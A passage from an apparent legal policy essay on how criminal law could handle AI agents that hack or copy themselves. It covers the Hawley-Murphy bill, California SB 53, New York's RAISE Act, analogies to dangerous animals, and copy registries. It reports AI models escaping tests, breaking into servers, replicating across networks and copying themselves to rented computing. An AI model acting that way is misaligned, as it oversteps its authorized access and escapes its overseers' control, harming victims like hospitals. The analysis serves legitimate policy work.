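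If an AI-driven worm uses an openly available model, as Guan and colleagues' worm did, there may be no large company to receive the order. Even the model's original developer would have no way to control the copies. To remove a copy from a hospital's server, the FBI would still need the hospital's consent or a warrant.

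## How the offence could be rewritten

Punishing someone for the presence of an unwanted AI on a hospital's servers may require a new offence, though the hospital can delete the AI without proving a crime. A Senate subcommittee discussed the options at a hearing on attacks by AI agents on September 30, 2026 (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). Paul Ohm told the senators that criminal law has a place, but that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human offenders, could limit hacking law in some cases (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). He encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, which would not depend on proof of fault.

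The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, compared AI agents to other products. He said that if a company recklessly makes an agent that crashes a hospital's emergency room, the people who made it should be responsible.

### Reckless operators and careless developers

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The bill does not appear to have become law by early December. Most of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the subcommittee stressed competition with China instead. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

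The bill would amend the CFAA. According to a Taiwanese news report, it sets separate tests for operators and developers (葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). An operator would be liable if it knew that an agent would "recklessly" cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that an agent could hack, but did not put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place. Press accounts do not give the proposed sentences, though Murphy said executives could face prison.

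The operator's test is confusing as worded, because a person who knows that damage will happen is doing more than taking a risk. Before the bill appeared, Roll Call described Hawley's plan more simply, as liability for "reckless deployment" by users and "reckless design" by AI firms.

The choice of words would decide Case 2, where a user gives an agent a lawful task and it breaks into a supplier's server. A user who had already seen the agent break into one server, but hoped it wouldn't do so again, would be acquitted if the prosecutor had to prove the user knew it would do damage. A jury could convict that user if recklessness were enough. A user with no warning would be innocent under either wording.

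The bill holds developers to a negligence standard, "should have known", so it may be stricter on the company that built the agent than on the person who sent it out. The standard applies only to the agent's ability to hack, not the chance that it will escape. A developer that tests its models' hacking skills, as OpenAI was doing in July, knows about that ability, so its trial would be almost entirely about whether its safeguards were reasonable.

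That question would have been close in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI restarted its tests after a serious warning but had fixed the flaws it knew about. A new law could not apply to that attack, however, because the Constitution forbids Congress to punish conduct that was not a crime when it happened.

### Prison for carelessness

Mike Godwin's objection to the Morris conviction, that criminal law is for people who set out to do bad things, is stronger against the bill because a developer could be guilty without wanting any break-in, whereas Morris at least meant to break into other people's computers.

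American courts sometimes imprison people for carelessness. In *United States v. Hanousek* (1999), a contractor's backhoe operator broke an oil pipeline beside a river in Alaska while the railroad manager responsible for the project was at home. The manager was convicted of negligently discharging oil and sentenced to six months in prison. The Ninth Circuit upheld his conviction, holding that ordinary negligence was enough under the Clean Water Act.

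*Hanousek* shows that Congress can punish negligence, but it is weak support for long prison sentences, because a first negligent offence under the Clean Water Act is only a misdemeanor. Protecting a pipeline from a backhoe is also a familiar job, while developers have no equally settled standard for containing a model that can find flaws they do not know about. A fair version of the bill would reserve prison for people who saw a serious risk and ignored it, and would fine companies for negligence.

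Fear of prosecution could also make developers more secretive. Anthropic found its models' break-ins by searching its old test records. If its engineers could have gone to prison for what those records showed, its lawyers might have advised against looking. Congress could reduce this problem by rewarding prompt disclosure, much as the Justice Department declines to prosecute the first company to report a price-fixing cartel it belonged to.

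Prosecutors would still need evidence of what the developer's staff knew and which safeguards they chose. At the hearing, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI evaluation company Apollo Research recommended preserving agents' "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out as it works. These records would help show why an agent attacked a server, but not whether an engineer had foreseen the attack. Hobbhahn also recommended requiring embedded evaluations while developers build and use their models. This might help more, because the evaluators could testify about the safeguards.

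### Published models and security research

The developer's test is especially awkward for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. 葉 explains that users can run these models on their own hardware and remove the safety restrictions. A prosecutor could argue that a safeguard the user can delete is not a reasonable one. If courts agreed, publishing any model that can hack could become a crime once someone's copy broke into a computer.

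More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that they strengthen defenses and increase transparency. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubts that the models have these benefits. Congress could rewrite the CFAA without settling this dispute. The law could hold a developer to the safeguards that were reasonable when it published the model, and make a user who deliberately removes them responsible for what follows.

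Researchers have a similar worry. Guan and colleagues built their AI-driven worm to hack, so they knew it could. If it had escaped from their sealed network, they would have had to defend their safeguards at a criminal trial. But a complete exemption for research would go too far, because the Hugging Face attack also began in a test. A better exemption would protect researchers only if they took precautions, such as isolating their test machines from the internet.

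### A rule for AI or for everyone?

Leonard Bailey had doubts about amending the CFAA because computer crime laws are supposed to be technology-neutral. An offence limited to "AI agents" would lead to arguments about what counts as one. A defendant whose worm used a small model only to guess passwords might argue that it was not an agent, even though the victims suffered the same damage.

Congress could avoid this by making it a crime to recklessly cause unauthorized access to a computer, whatever the program. That would apply equally to an AI agent and a badly written conventional worm. It would also cover more people than Hawley and Murphy seem to have in mind, such as a network engineer whose scanning tool ends up in another company's systems after several warnings. The CFAA's short-lived offence of reckless transmission was also technology-neutral. A neutral offence seems better suited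 to operators, whose fault is much the same with any dangerous program. A neutral rule for developers is harder to write, because a duty to build safeguards against a program's own choices makes little sense for a program that doesn't make choices.

### What if a human had done it?

Another approach is to compare an AI's conduct with a human crime, as California and New York do in their laws on the most powerful AI models. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. These include the risk that a model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

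The comparison lets the law describe an AI as doing the equivalent of theft without anyone having to decide whether the AI has a guilty mind. For hacking, SB 53 uses the word "cyberattack" instead of the comparison, probably because that word describes an event and does not imply a guilty person.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further. It covered a model's conduct if the same conduct by a human would be a state crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing changes that brought it closer to California's law.

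Neither law makes anyone guilty of hacking. The comparison helps to define the dangers that developers must plan for and report. Under SB 53, a danger counts only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A large developer that fails to report a serious incident can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million, but that penalty does not punish the attack itself.

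Congress could write the offence so that a break-in by an AI counts as unauthorized access whenever a human who did the same thing would be guilty. This would help in Case 4, where a copy that no one operates makes further copies, because the prosecutor would no longer have to argue that somebody was "using" the copy. It would also put Ohm's comparison of agents with employees into law. But the prosecutor would still need a defendant, and Congress would have to define what that person did wrong.

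One option is to remove the requirement that the defendant did something wrong. The essay *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes treating an AI's actions as its owner's, so that courts never have to examine the AI's intent. It compares AI to farm animals, whose owners are responsible for the damage they cause. The essay acknowledges that this rule is generally civil. So is the similar rule for dynamite blasting, which Tech Policy Press applies to advanced AI. It is reasonable to make an owner pay for a field their animals trampled, even if the fence was sound, but not to send the owner to prison for it.

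A California statute already stops defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI autonomously caused the harm, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). A similar rule in criminal law might help prosecutors prove causation in Case 4, but intent would still be missing.

### Punishing the risk before the break-in

Legislators could instead make it a crime to run a system that can copy itself if the person running it hasn't taken certain precautions. The guilty act would then be something a person did, such as starting a test on a machine with an open internet connection. Prosecutors would not have to trace a break-in through several generations of copies, and they could bring charges before any break-in happened.

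Many states already punish reckless endangerment. The *Model Penal Code*'s version covers anyone who recklessly does something that may put another person in danger of death or serious injury. A prosecutor might use such a law against a developer who knew that its model was likely to reach a hospital's life-support systems. The law would not cover an attack on a library of AI models, which endangers data and money but does not ordinarily endanger anyone's life.

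Laws on dangerous animals offer a closer model. In California, a person who knows an animal is dangerous and keeps it without ordinary care commits a felony if it kills someone who took reasonable precautions. The jury also convicted Marjorie Knoller and her husband of this offence. The test for developers in the Hawley and Murphy bill has nearly the same structure, since it combines knowledge of what the agent can do with a failure to control it.

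Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 is stricter, because the owner of a dog that is dangerously out of control can be guilty without having been careless. But in *R v Robinson-Pierre* (2013), the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of a man whose pit bull attacked police officers after they broke into his home and the dog got into the street. The court held that an owner is guilty only if something they did or failed to do contributed to the dog being out of control. A developer whose model escaped because a burglar connected the test machine to the internet could similarly argue that they did not contribute to the escape.

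The hardest part would be defining a system that can replicate. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports an experiment by Anthropic in which an openly available model spread to all eight machines on a network in four of five trials. The researchers had made the machines trivially easy to break into. A model that succeeds there may fail on a well-defended network, so the legislature or a regulator would have to specify how difficult a test for replication should be. If the test were too easy, the offence could cover a hobbyist running an ordinary downloaded model on a home computer.

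The precautions would also need regular updates. In September, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler proposed a bill to create new security standards for AI agents (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). A criminal law that required people to follow standards like these would give developers and researchers clearer notice than the word "reasonable" does. But a company could follow outdated standards in full while ignoring a new risk that its own engineers had seen.

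This approach works best in Case 3, where a model under test escapes and copies itself to a stranger's machine, because the staff chose the test environment and could have checked it. The approach fits Case 2 much less well, because the user bought an ordinary office product and cannot inspect the model. There, the law should put that duty on the developer unless the user has switched the precautions off.

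### Banning replication

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a broader prohibition, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, had reported that Sanders was planning a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause AI development more broadly. According to the Reason magazine article *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the Act would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, but it is unclear whether self-replication is one of them.

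A ban on AI models that can copy themselves could apply to a developer before its model had done so. It could also apply in Case 5, where an AI copies itself to computing capacity rented through a valid account and commits no obvious computer crime. But openly available models have already replicated in experiments, so the ban could make many existing models illegal.

A narrower law could allow such models and prohibit only copying that no person has approved. This would not cover ordinary cloud software, since a business that sets its software to start extra copies on busy days has approved them in advance. But a ban on unapproved copying doesn't establish who is liable. If an agent copies itself without its operator's knowledge, the operator has not yet committed any wrong. A fair law would make the operator liable only if they found the copy and knowingly left it running.

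### Registering every copy

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes to permit replication but require each copy to be registered when it is made. The register would link the copy to the agent that created it and to a responsible person or company. That person or company would decide in advance whether the agent may replicate, how many copies and generations are allowed, and which machines the copies may use. Withdrawing the original agent's authority would also withdraw its copies' authority.

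Banks, airlines and other registered businesses would refuse to deal with unregistered copies, so a copy that needed to rent a server or sell its work would have trouble getting money and computing power. The paper acknowledges that this would not stop someone, or an AI, from copying an open-weight model onto unregistered hardware.

A criminal registration requirement would create a legal duty to act, which the CFAA does not impose on someone who merely fails to switch off a copy. Federal law already takes this approach to certain dangerous pathogens, which also multiply without human help. Knowingly possessing one without the required registration carries up to five years in prison. These pathogens are much easier to control than AI systems, though, because few people have them and they can't be downloaded.

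The records would not always help the prosecutor. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that an operator who recorded exactly what an agent was allowed to do could not credibly call its conduct unforeseen. But in a criminal trial, a recorded rule against replication could just as easily show that the operator did not want the agent to copy itself. The paper limits its argument to disputes between the operator and those it has dealt with, so it does not claim to settle this point.

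Senator Mark Warner proposed a different kind of registry in his AI AGENT Act, which he introduced as S. 5051 on July 21, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The bill would create a Federal Trade Commission registry of trusted agents and require agents to show websites that they have valid authorization, according to a summary from Warner's office (2026). This could make it easier to prove that an agent lacked permission, but the summary does not mention registering each copy.

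### The five cases under the proposals

The table shows how each proposal would apply if legislators made it an offence with the limits suggested above. The Hawley and Murphy column is based on an interpretation of their bill in which operators are guilty only if they were reckless.

| | Hawley and Murphy bill | AI's conduct judged as a human's | Running a replicating system without precautions | Ban on unapproved copying | Duty to register copies |
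|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: a person releases an AI-driven worm | Guilty, but existing law usually covers this | Guilty, but adds little | Guilty, even if the worm infects nobody | Depends on the wording, because the person approved the copying | Guilty if they knowingly leave copies unregistered |
| Case 2: an agent with a lawful task breaks in | User guilty if they ignored a serious risk; developer guilty if safeguards were unreasonable | The break-in counts as hacking, but someone's fault remains to be proved | Developer may be guilty; user guilty if they removed the precautions | User guilty only if they find the copy and leave it running | User guilty only if they know of the copy and fail to register it |
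| Case 3: a model escapes from a test | Developer guilty if safeguards were unreasonable | As in Case 2 | Developer guilty if the precautions were missing | Staff guilty only if they knowingly leave the copy running | Developer guilty only if it knows of the copy and fails to register it |
| Case 4: a copy without an operator makes more copies | Possible charge against whoever built or started the first system, if causation holds | Solves the problem of who is using the copy, but not whose fault it is | Possible charge over the first system, regardless of later copies | No defendant unless someone knew and could stop it | No defendant if nobody is responsible for the copy |
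| Case 5: an AI copies itself to rented capacity | Probably no offence without hacking | Probably no offence, since a human could do the same | Guilty if the precautions included a limit on copying | Operator guilty if they knowingly leave the copy running | Operator guilty if they know of the copy and fail to register it |
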